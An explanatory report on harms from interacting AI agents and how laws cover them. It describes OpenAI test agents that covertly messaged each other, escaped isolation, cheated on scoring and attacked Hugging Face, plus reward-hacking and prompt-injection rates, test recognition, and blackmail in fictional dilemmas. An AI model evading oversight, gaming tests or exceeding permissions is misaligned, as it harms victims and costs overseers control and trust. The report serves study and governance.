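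### How many parties were on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, had more than 1.5 million registered agents. Security researchers traced them to about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Moltbook may therefore be less useful for studying a large, open agent population than it first appeared.

If thousands of Moltbook accounts take up the same idea, the agents may have influenced each other, or a few owners may have given many agents the same instructions. Without a reliable link from agents to owners, an observer cannot tell which happened. The posts are therefore poor evidence of how independent agents behave together. Moltbook does provide good evidence that open platforms lack agent identity, meaning a verifiable credential that ties an agent to an accountable principal.

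### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concentrates on the events of 7 to 13 July. The researchers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

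In May, during training, agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart had begun leaving each other messages in a service they all used to obtain software. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with the consequences in July did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity made the service fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its tests.

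On the evening of 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task left a request for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. The agents got around the controls that separated them from one another and from the internet. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began around 10 July and gave them access to a limited amount of private data.

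Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before a security alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation there. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

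Some details may change. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from cuts they point out. The researchers had too many records to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes overlooked evidence or made confident mistakes, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

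### Which faults came from single agents?

OpenAI named four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. One simple way to sort them is by whether each could have occurred with only one agent running.

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend, as when a student steals the answer sheet. OpenAI found that increasingly elaborate cheating appeared during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it.

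The agents were also too persistent, which would have been a problem even with one agent working alone. They rarely gave up, even when a task had no known solution, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Unauthorised communication needs at least two agents and somewhere to leave a message, but each agent that joined in was also ignoring the limits of its own task. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training that taught agents to work in teams, a skill that is useful elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says he was not so surprised, and his company runs spaces where people's agents coordinate through a shared message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*).

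The clearest fault that arises when agents interact is that one adopts another's goals. One agent at first did not run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as permission. A developer could still test a single agent for this fault by sending it a false authorisation from an invented colleague, but a test without any messages would miss it.

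Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. A lone agent would have had no reason to do that. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack took part in the attack. A few declined on ethical grounds, and some of those tried to obstruct the rest, but none reported the attack to OpenAI.

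Agents' influence on each other may not fully explain such high participation, because most of the agents were copies of one unreleased model. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model tend to share its weaknesses, so part of what looks like peer pressure may be correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they run on the same model.

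Most plausibly, faults in single agents started the incident and interaction made it much larger. OpenAI's later tests support the claim about single agents. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's ordinary users get.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If the share of agents that attempt an attack falls from 10% to 0.1%, about ten in a population of 10,000 would still try. Proper isolation would keep those ten attempts separate, but if the agents share a message board, one success can spread to hundreds of others within hours, as happened in July.

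### Did the remedies address the model or the infrastructure?

OpenAI is changing both its models and its infrastructure. In training, it is rewarding agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It is also isolating test environments more strictly from each other and from the internet.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had tuned the monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour seen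 in the incident before making it.

When OpenAI rebuilt the message service in early July, it removed the old messages and closed some of the gaps but left the agents' habits as they were. The agents had a new board on the day the tests resumed. This was not a fair test of isolation, because OpenAI did not yet understand what the agents had been using the service for, but it does suggest that closing one known channel achieves little while agents still have a reason to look for another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who also expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

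These remedies were available because one company owned the agents, the test and the message service. In Reid and colleagues' terms this was singular governance, the easiest setting to control. OpenAI could lock away the model and halt its training runs without asking anyone, while Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. If the 700 agents had belonged to 50 companies, each could have retrained or stopped only its own agents, and perhaps none would have seen enough messages to recognise an organised attack.

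### Simulated, observed and still unknown

The strongest simulation evidence is for tacit collusion between language-model agents. Several teams have produced it with models from different companies, and they broadly agree on what weakens it. The evidence on shared conventions and resources is thinner and comes from stylised games in which the researchers chose the rewards. None of these experiments can show how common the behaviour is in real markets. Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using language models to set prices too recently to have produced large-scale public data, although Delta Air Lines already uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares.

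The petrol stations provide the strongest field evidence that interaction itself can cause harm, because a single adopter made no difference. The Flash Crash of 2010 had already shown how quickly automated reactions by older trading software can amplify each other. The Hugging Face incident involved modern agents and a real victim, but the agents had one owner and reduced safeguards. Project Deal used real goods in an artificial market, so it falls between a simulation and a field study.

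This evidence includes no case of serious harm from language-model agents that had unrelated owners and had each passed a reasonable safety test. Such cases matter most to the argument for interaction rules, but so far only theory, simulation and analogy with simpler software suggest that they would occur. None of these studies tested an interaction rule on such agents outside a simulation to see whether it reduces harm.

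The gap may partly reflect what data researchers can get. Few agents from different companies deal with each other yet, and when they do, the records are split between separate firms. Assad and colleagues could study petrol stations because Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, and the authorities share the data. But the same disclosure gives pricing software every competitor's prices, which makes it easier to punish a price cut.

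## How much can controls on individual agents achieve?

A company that deploys an agent can change the agent's instructions, permissions and budget within a day, without getting consent from the companies whose agents it interacts with or waiting for better evidence on how agents from different companies behave together. The usual controls on individual agents also prevent a good deal of harm between agents, although they barely reduce some kinds.

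### What each control can prevent

The principle of least privilege gives an agent only the access its task requires. Agents can defeat this if one borrows another's access. Suppose a payroll agent may read salary records but a scheduling agent may not. The scheduling agent asks for an employee's salary, and the payroll agent assumes someone has approved the request and sends the figure. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive action, not just at the start of a job, and narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates work to another. A company can also keep the real data away from its agents by having them work with placeholders, such as "salary of employee 12". An ordinary program then fills in the figure after checking that the recipient may see it.

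Caps on spending and other resources limit the damage from mistakes but don't prevent them. If either of the two Amazon booksellers had set a maximum price of $500, their programs could not have driven a textbook's price into the millions. Reid and colleagues suggest similar limits on how many helper agents can run at once, and an expiry time for each helper, so that it doesn't keep running after the agent that started it has stopped.

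Human approval works best for rare, important decisions. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can check 240 in an eight-hour day, and a few busy agents can produce more than that in an hour. Overloaded reviewers tend to approve requests by reflex. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest capping each reviewer's workload, letting software handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers may also have less written reasoning to check in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

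An agent should also treat messages from other agents as untrusted information, not as instructions to obey. This is difficult because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text. An attacker can hide a command in the message, a technique called prompt injection. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one agent similarly took another's "GO" message for permission. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, describes in *Latest News* a contest it held in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all. It is therefore safer to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to keep any agent that reads strangers' messages away from valuable data and payments.

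Testing before deployment can show whether these protections hold. A developer can send the agent false authorisations or contradictory data, or make a partner agent stop replying halfway through a job, and see whether the agent asks for help or guesses. Alignment training is more ambitious, because it is meant to make an agent behave well even in situations that no rule or test covers. If it works, it should reduce deception and needless conflict between agents as well as harm to users.

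### The case for starting with individual agents

A regulator can order a company to limit its agent's permissions, then inspect the settings and logs to see whether the company obeyed. If 40 sellers' agents push each other's prices up, the regulator has no single company to give such an order to, because each seller controls only its own prices and sees only its own records.

Better individual agents would also prevent many failures that look collective. In mid-2025, four agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and didn't point out that there was no list. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was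 real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Reid and colleagues present this episode as a failure of shared understanding, and it could not have spread so far without shared files. But it started with two ordinary faults in individual agents, when one made something up and another covered for it. If the model had tended to do neither, the episode would have ended in its first minute.

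Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of a chain of agents in which one plans the work, one carries it out and one criticises it. A flawed plan was the largest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In another study they cite, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, and the rest had other causes. Better training of individual agents could prevent even some of the miscoordination, such as failing to ask for clarification.

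A company can avoid many of the remaining risks by giving its agent a narrower job. Suppose an insurer's agent only copies dates and amounts from claim documents into a form. It doesn't need to negotiate, buy anything or follow instructions in the documents. If a hostile agent wrote one of those documents, the worst result is probably a wrong entry, which another program can check. Reid and colleagues advise asking first whether a task needs an agent, because a fixed sequence of steps may be enough.

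Narrow agents are also less useful, since they can't solve problems that their designers did not foresee. This matters little for now, because few organisations have connected their agents to anyone else's, and Reid and colleagues found it unclear whether highly autonomous agents have any viable use in dealing with outsiders. If such uses appear, companies that keep their agents narrow will lose business to those that don't.

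### How much the choice of model matters

In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. The company also runs private tests for AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and keeps control of the findings. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on tasks by reward hacking.

In tests across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A company that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra would cut cheating on such tasks by a factor of nearly 80, without anyone else's cooperation.

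A model that seldom cheats is not necessarily good at resisting manipulation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding in 2.3% of cases within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. But Google also had the model that did worst on cheating. A single "safe model" label would hide such differences, and a company whose agent reads strangers' messages should care most about resistance to prompt injection.

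Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks*. Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same Opus model. Models differed greatly on both tests, but a regulator could not set a maximum cheating rate without also specifying the test. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

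The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every frontier model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but then took them. AISI treats its figures as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

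Low cheating rates also add up across a group. If each of 100 agents independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating on a task, there is a 55% chance that at least one will.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Nobody can test every situation an agent will meet, so a lot depends on whether alignment training generalises, or improves behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined this in older Claude models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas.

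They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

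Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of these conversations worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better in a broader audit. This suggests that explaining why an action is right generalises further than demonstrating the action.

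Two other projects had similar results. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's normal training, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating elsewhere. In the other project, a team led by Chloe Li gave a model documents explaining its intended values before showing it any examples of good behaviour. Harmful behaviour in one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 54% to 7% in scenarios where the agent learned it was about to be shut down. Models that had learned rules without reasons tended to reinterpret the rules to justify harm, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. The team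 did not test whether the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers use to make agents more capable.

Anthropic's broader experience is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The boundary between contexts can be sharp. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

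These findings are compatible, because the results depend on what the training contains, and developers can't yet reliably predict which situations a given kind of training will affect. Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail problem arose largely because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. Its good behaviour in chats did not carry over to its work as an agent. Good behaviour by an agent working with one user may likewise fail to carry over to a market full of other agents. Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, so their results offer little evidence on whether a well-trained agent would avoid tacit collusion or overfishing a lake.

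### Harms that remain when every agent complies

Suppose all these controls worked perfectly, so that every agent resisted malicious messages, stayed within its permissions and budget, and never lied or cheated. Two sellers' agents could still learn that cutting prices is unprofitable. Each price would be within the agent's authority, and a manager who approved each one would probably see nothing wrong. People represented by a weaker bargaining agent would still get worse deals.

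Privacy can suffer in a similar way. Three companies' agents might each properly disclose one fact about the same unnamed customer, the first giving the customer's town, the second their profession, and the third their age. An agent that collects all three facts may be able to identify the person, even though no company disclosed anything it was supposed to protect.

Spending limits on individual agents protect their owners but not the market. If 100,000 shoppers' agents each have a limit of $200 and all respond to the same false report of a shortage, they can spend $20 million on one product without any agent exceeding its limit, and may cause a real shortage.

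Good individual decisions could make correlated failure worse. If most companies choose the same model because of its safety ranking, each gets a more reliable agent, but an undiscovered flaw will affect them all at once. Buying from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

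### Why simulated partners are a weak test

A developer could look for these harms by testing an agent with simulated customers, competitors and attackers. This works fairly well for a company that owns every agent in the system, because it can test the combination it will deploy. A company whose agent will interact with other parties' agents has to guess which ones it will encounter. A catalogue of just 30 agents contains 142,506 possible groups of five. Testing each group for one hour would take 16 years, and updates would make the early results obsolete long before the testing finished.

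The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic had trained this model on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A simulated market could mislead in both ways, particularly if its traders were more polite or predictable than real ones.

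Pass/fail tests also hide how likely an exchange is to be harmful. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a test may label an exchange safe when the estimated probability that it is beneficial is only 60%. If that estimate is accurate, about 400 of every 1,000 such exchanges will be harmful. They also describe an agent that repeatedly modified itself to cut costs and kept passing every pass/fail test while the quality of its work fell. They propose recording the probability of harm instead of a verdict, which would reveal a gradual decline. However, someone still has to add up the probabilities across all the agents, and a company can do that only for its own agents.

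### When some operators do not comply

Some operators will ignore the rules, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. How much this matters to everyone else depends on the kind of harm.

Controls on individual agents can stop an attack that spreads from agent to agent even if some agents don't comply. Suppose each compromised agent makes 15 attempts on each of ten others, chosen at random. If all agents resisted as well as Gemini 4 Argon did in Gray Swan's test, each compromised agent would compromise only 0.23 others on average, and the attack would die out. If all were as weak as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, each would compromise more than nine. In a mixed population, the attack starts to grow once about 8% of agents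 are weak. Below that level, the strong agents protect the weak ones, much as widespread vaccination protects unvaccinated people. The 8% is only an illustration, because real agents don't choose contacts at random and real attackers improve.

Shared resources are different, because those who ignore the rules gain from it. In the lake example, five careful agents each take 12 tonnes when the lake is full and nothing otherwise. If three of the owners switch to agents that take 12 tonnes every month, the lake survives but is full only every third month, so each careful agent catches a third as much as each of the others. If a fourth owner then switches, the lake is empty in the fourth month, and the one remaining careful agent cannot prevent this, however well it behaves.

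### Could agents learn to avoid collective harm?

The work on alignment training suggests a more ambitious approach of teaching agents to notice when many reasonable actions would add up to a bad result. The GovSim experiments provide some evidence that this can help, since agents preserved shared resources more successfully when prompted to ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. If explanations generalise better than demonstrations, a developer might teach this reasoning with examples about fish and restaurant tables and hope that it also works for bandwidth or hospital appointments.

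An agent with this training would still need information it usually lacks. An assistant trying to avoid booking too many tables has to know roughly how many other assistants are also booking them. It could limit itself to one booking, but in a quiet week this would inconvenience its user without helping anyone else.

The same training could do harm in a market. A seller's agent that asks what would happen if every seller cut its price will conclude that they would all earn less, so the reasoning that leads agents to preserve the lake would also lead them to keep prices high. The agent would have to recognise when people want cooperation and when they want competition. A developer could train it to give weight to customers' interests as well as its owner's, but it would then sometimes charge less than its owner would like, and the owner decides which agent to use.

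## What do current laws and safety frameworks cover?

A company has little reason to use an agent that earns it less money but benefits everyone else, unless a law or industry standard requires it. Few existing rules require this. Most AI laws and safety frameworks give each company duties regarding its own models and products, and only briefly mention how those products interact with other agents.

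### The EU AI Act regulates one system at a time

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most comprehensive AI law so far. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that the law's rules depend on what people use a system for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The provider, usually the developer, has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and watch how the system performs. An agent that screens job applicants will therefore have to meet the high-risk rules, but one that negotiates the price of a used bicycle will not.

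The rules fit even a single agent poorly. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice, because highly capable agents appeared only after it was drafted. For example, the Act requires accuracy, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single right answer to check against. They also object that the Act's list of attacks to guard against reflects older threats, such as tampering with training data, and does not fit prompt injection. That gap may be smaller than they suggest, since the list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably covers a malicious message from another agent.

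The Act partly addresses interaction. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their products after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how those products interact with other AI systems. But the provider of a hiring agent can study only the exchanges in which its own product takes part. Article 72 gives it no right to see other companies' logs and does not require anyone to combine several providers' analyses. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on this monitoring, including a voluntary template, and could use that guidance to specify what an analysis of interactions should contain.

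Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of interactive AI to tell individuals that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act* summary of the Commission's guidelines describes this as a duty towards individuals. The rule does not require a personal agent to identify itself when it deals only with a program, as it may when it checks a traveller in on an airline's website.

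Who supervises an agent also depends on whether the same company made its underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, generally makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and the model. If different companies made them, a national authority usually supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority supervises an agent built with HubSpot's Breeze on OpenAI's models. If those two agents mishandled a refund between them, each supervisor would have authority over only one of the agents.

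The same amendments let the Commission supervise AI that is part of a very large online platform, starting from the risk assessments and audits that the platform must already produce under other EU law. This comes close to regulating shared infrastructure, but it covers the platform's own AI and not the agents that visitors bring.

### Which duties apply now

The July amendments also postponed most of the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the new timetable. Rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments did not change the duties on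 developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is not in the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. On the most natural reading, Article 73 has applied since August but does not yet cover any product. Even after the postponed rules take effect, systems already on the market will mostly stay outside the Act until their makers significantly change the design.

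The amendments mention agents by name. Organisations that want to certify high-risk systems must state which types they can assess, and "Agentic AI" appears under the last code on the list of types, for emerging technologies. The code adds no duties for agents or their makers.

### What the Act means by "systemic risk"

The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term refers to the capabilities and reach of a single model, whose harmful effects could spread widely through the products that use it, rather than to risks from whole systems. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Many smaller models could together cause just as much damage without any of them qualifying.

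Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail how to do this. The code is voluntary and, according to the amending regulation, has limited legal effect. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show compliance, while others must do so in some other way.

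The Code deals with interaction more directly than the Act does. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), written by two staff members of the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interaction. The Code's list of model tendencies that could create systemic risk includes collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems, the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe.

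However, each developer considers these tendencies only for its own model. It could look for collusion by having copies of the model trade with each other, but the Code doesn't require it to include other companies' agents. The Code's rules on internal responsibility also cover only how each provider manages its own risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider has to allocate four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

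The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover. TNW reported in July that the unit with these powers had 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and how each company had changed its safety practices. The answers should let the Commission compare the two companies' incidents, which neither company could do from its own records.

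### Does Article 73 assume one system and one occurrence?

Once the rules cover high-risk systems, providers will normally have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

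The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply this definition.

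*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft wrongly assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by one AI system. Its counterexamples include the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers gave Claude a series of apparently innocent tasks. The damage came from the tasks in combination, so it was unclear which event a company would have had to report. They want the guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can result from interaction between systems, and to cover harm that accumulates over several occurrences.

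The draft's four examples of indirect harm support the objection, since each involves one AI system and one person or organisation relying on it, such as a doctor misled by a faulty analysis of a scan. But a footnote quotes an OECD definition that covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". According to the draft, EU reporting seeks to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

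The draft's test of causation also allows several systems to be causes of the same harm. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. Suppose fishing were a high-risk use. On the lake with five agents, the stock would have survived if any one of them had never fished, so each agent's fishing is a cause. With six agents, the lake would still empty if one stayed away, though in the third month instead of the second. Each agent's fishing would then be a cause only if emptying the lake a month later counts as a different harm.

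It is less clear that anything reportable has happened. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a system not performing as intended. A fishing agent that takes its permitted 12 tonnes is doing what its provider intended. The draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, but this agent's own behaviour is expected. The change that Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose would help, because a provider would also have to consider unexpected results of its agent's interaction with others.

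However, rewriting the guidance would not bring their best-known examples under Article 73. Setting petrol prices and trading shares are not on the high-risk list, and overpaying for petrol does not clearly fit any of the four harms. Competition law and financial regulation are more likely remedies. For cascading power cuts, another of their examples, separate EU rules already require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant disruptions within 24 hours. In such sectors, the draft limits Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights.

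The point about cumulative harm does apply to uses on the high-risk list. Suppose ten employers use screening agents from ten different providers, and every agent consults a shared record of earlier rejections. One agent rejects 30 people because of their ethnicity, and the other nine then reject them because of the record. Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Each provider might reasonably consider 30 cases too few to report, even though those 30 people cannot get a job with any of the ten employers.

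If the providers did report, the information would at least be collected in one place, the Commission, because national authorities have to notify it of every serious incident. An analyst there could notice if ten companies reported similar incidents. But the draft's entry on the Commission's role is one unfinished line that mentions an alert system.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the lack of a reporting channel for users, researchers and whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool that the AI Office has since opened. People and businesses can use it to report alleged infringements by the providers that the office supervises. The tool will not help when every provider has followed the rules but their agents' combined behaviour causes harm.

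The critics expected the guidance to become legally binding in August 2026, but guidance of this kind only explains a law. A final version could improve the draft's examples and its account of causation, but the words "an AI system" are in the Act, so only new legislation can change them. The delay gives the Commission until December 2027, when the first high-risk rules take effect, to revise the guidance.

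### Did anyone have to report the July 2026 incident?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Under the Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

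One source of doubt is that the duty to report applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal model OpenAI had never released. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

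OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, but nobody stole anything and no measurable harm followed. The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, so TNW could find no obvious deadline for unintended behaviour that has caused no harm.

A developer can still see more activity than the companies that use its model. If the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to 50 companies but all run on one released model, that model's developer would have had the duty to report. It could have covered all 50 companies' activity in one report if its monitoring had linked that activity. If the agents had run on several developers' models, each developer would have seen only part of the attack.

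Laws in three US states would probably have required less. California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

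Whether each condition was met is arguable. OpenAI's agents used stolen information on its test, but they may have been using every available means to solve the tasks. The test was designed to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition would be the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They point out that a developer may not know whether all these conditions hold until someone has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation.

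The category also describes one model deceiving one developer. Whether one agent or 700 attacked Hugging Face matters only as evidence of how far the risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena want future reports to answer questions about the test environment, the agents' instructions and how OpenAI detected the breach. They don't ask what the agents communicated to each other. They were writing in July, before the detailed accounts of the agents' message board appeared.

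### Guidance from governments

Some governments have published non-binding guidance on AI agents, which discusses interactions between agents more explicitly than the laws do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what each agent can do, make specific people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

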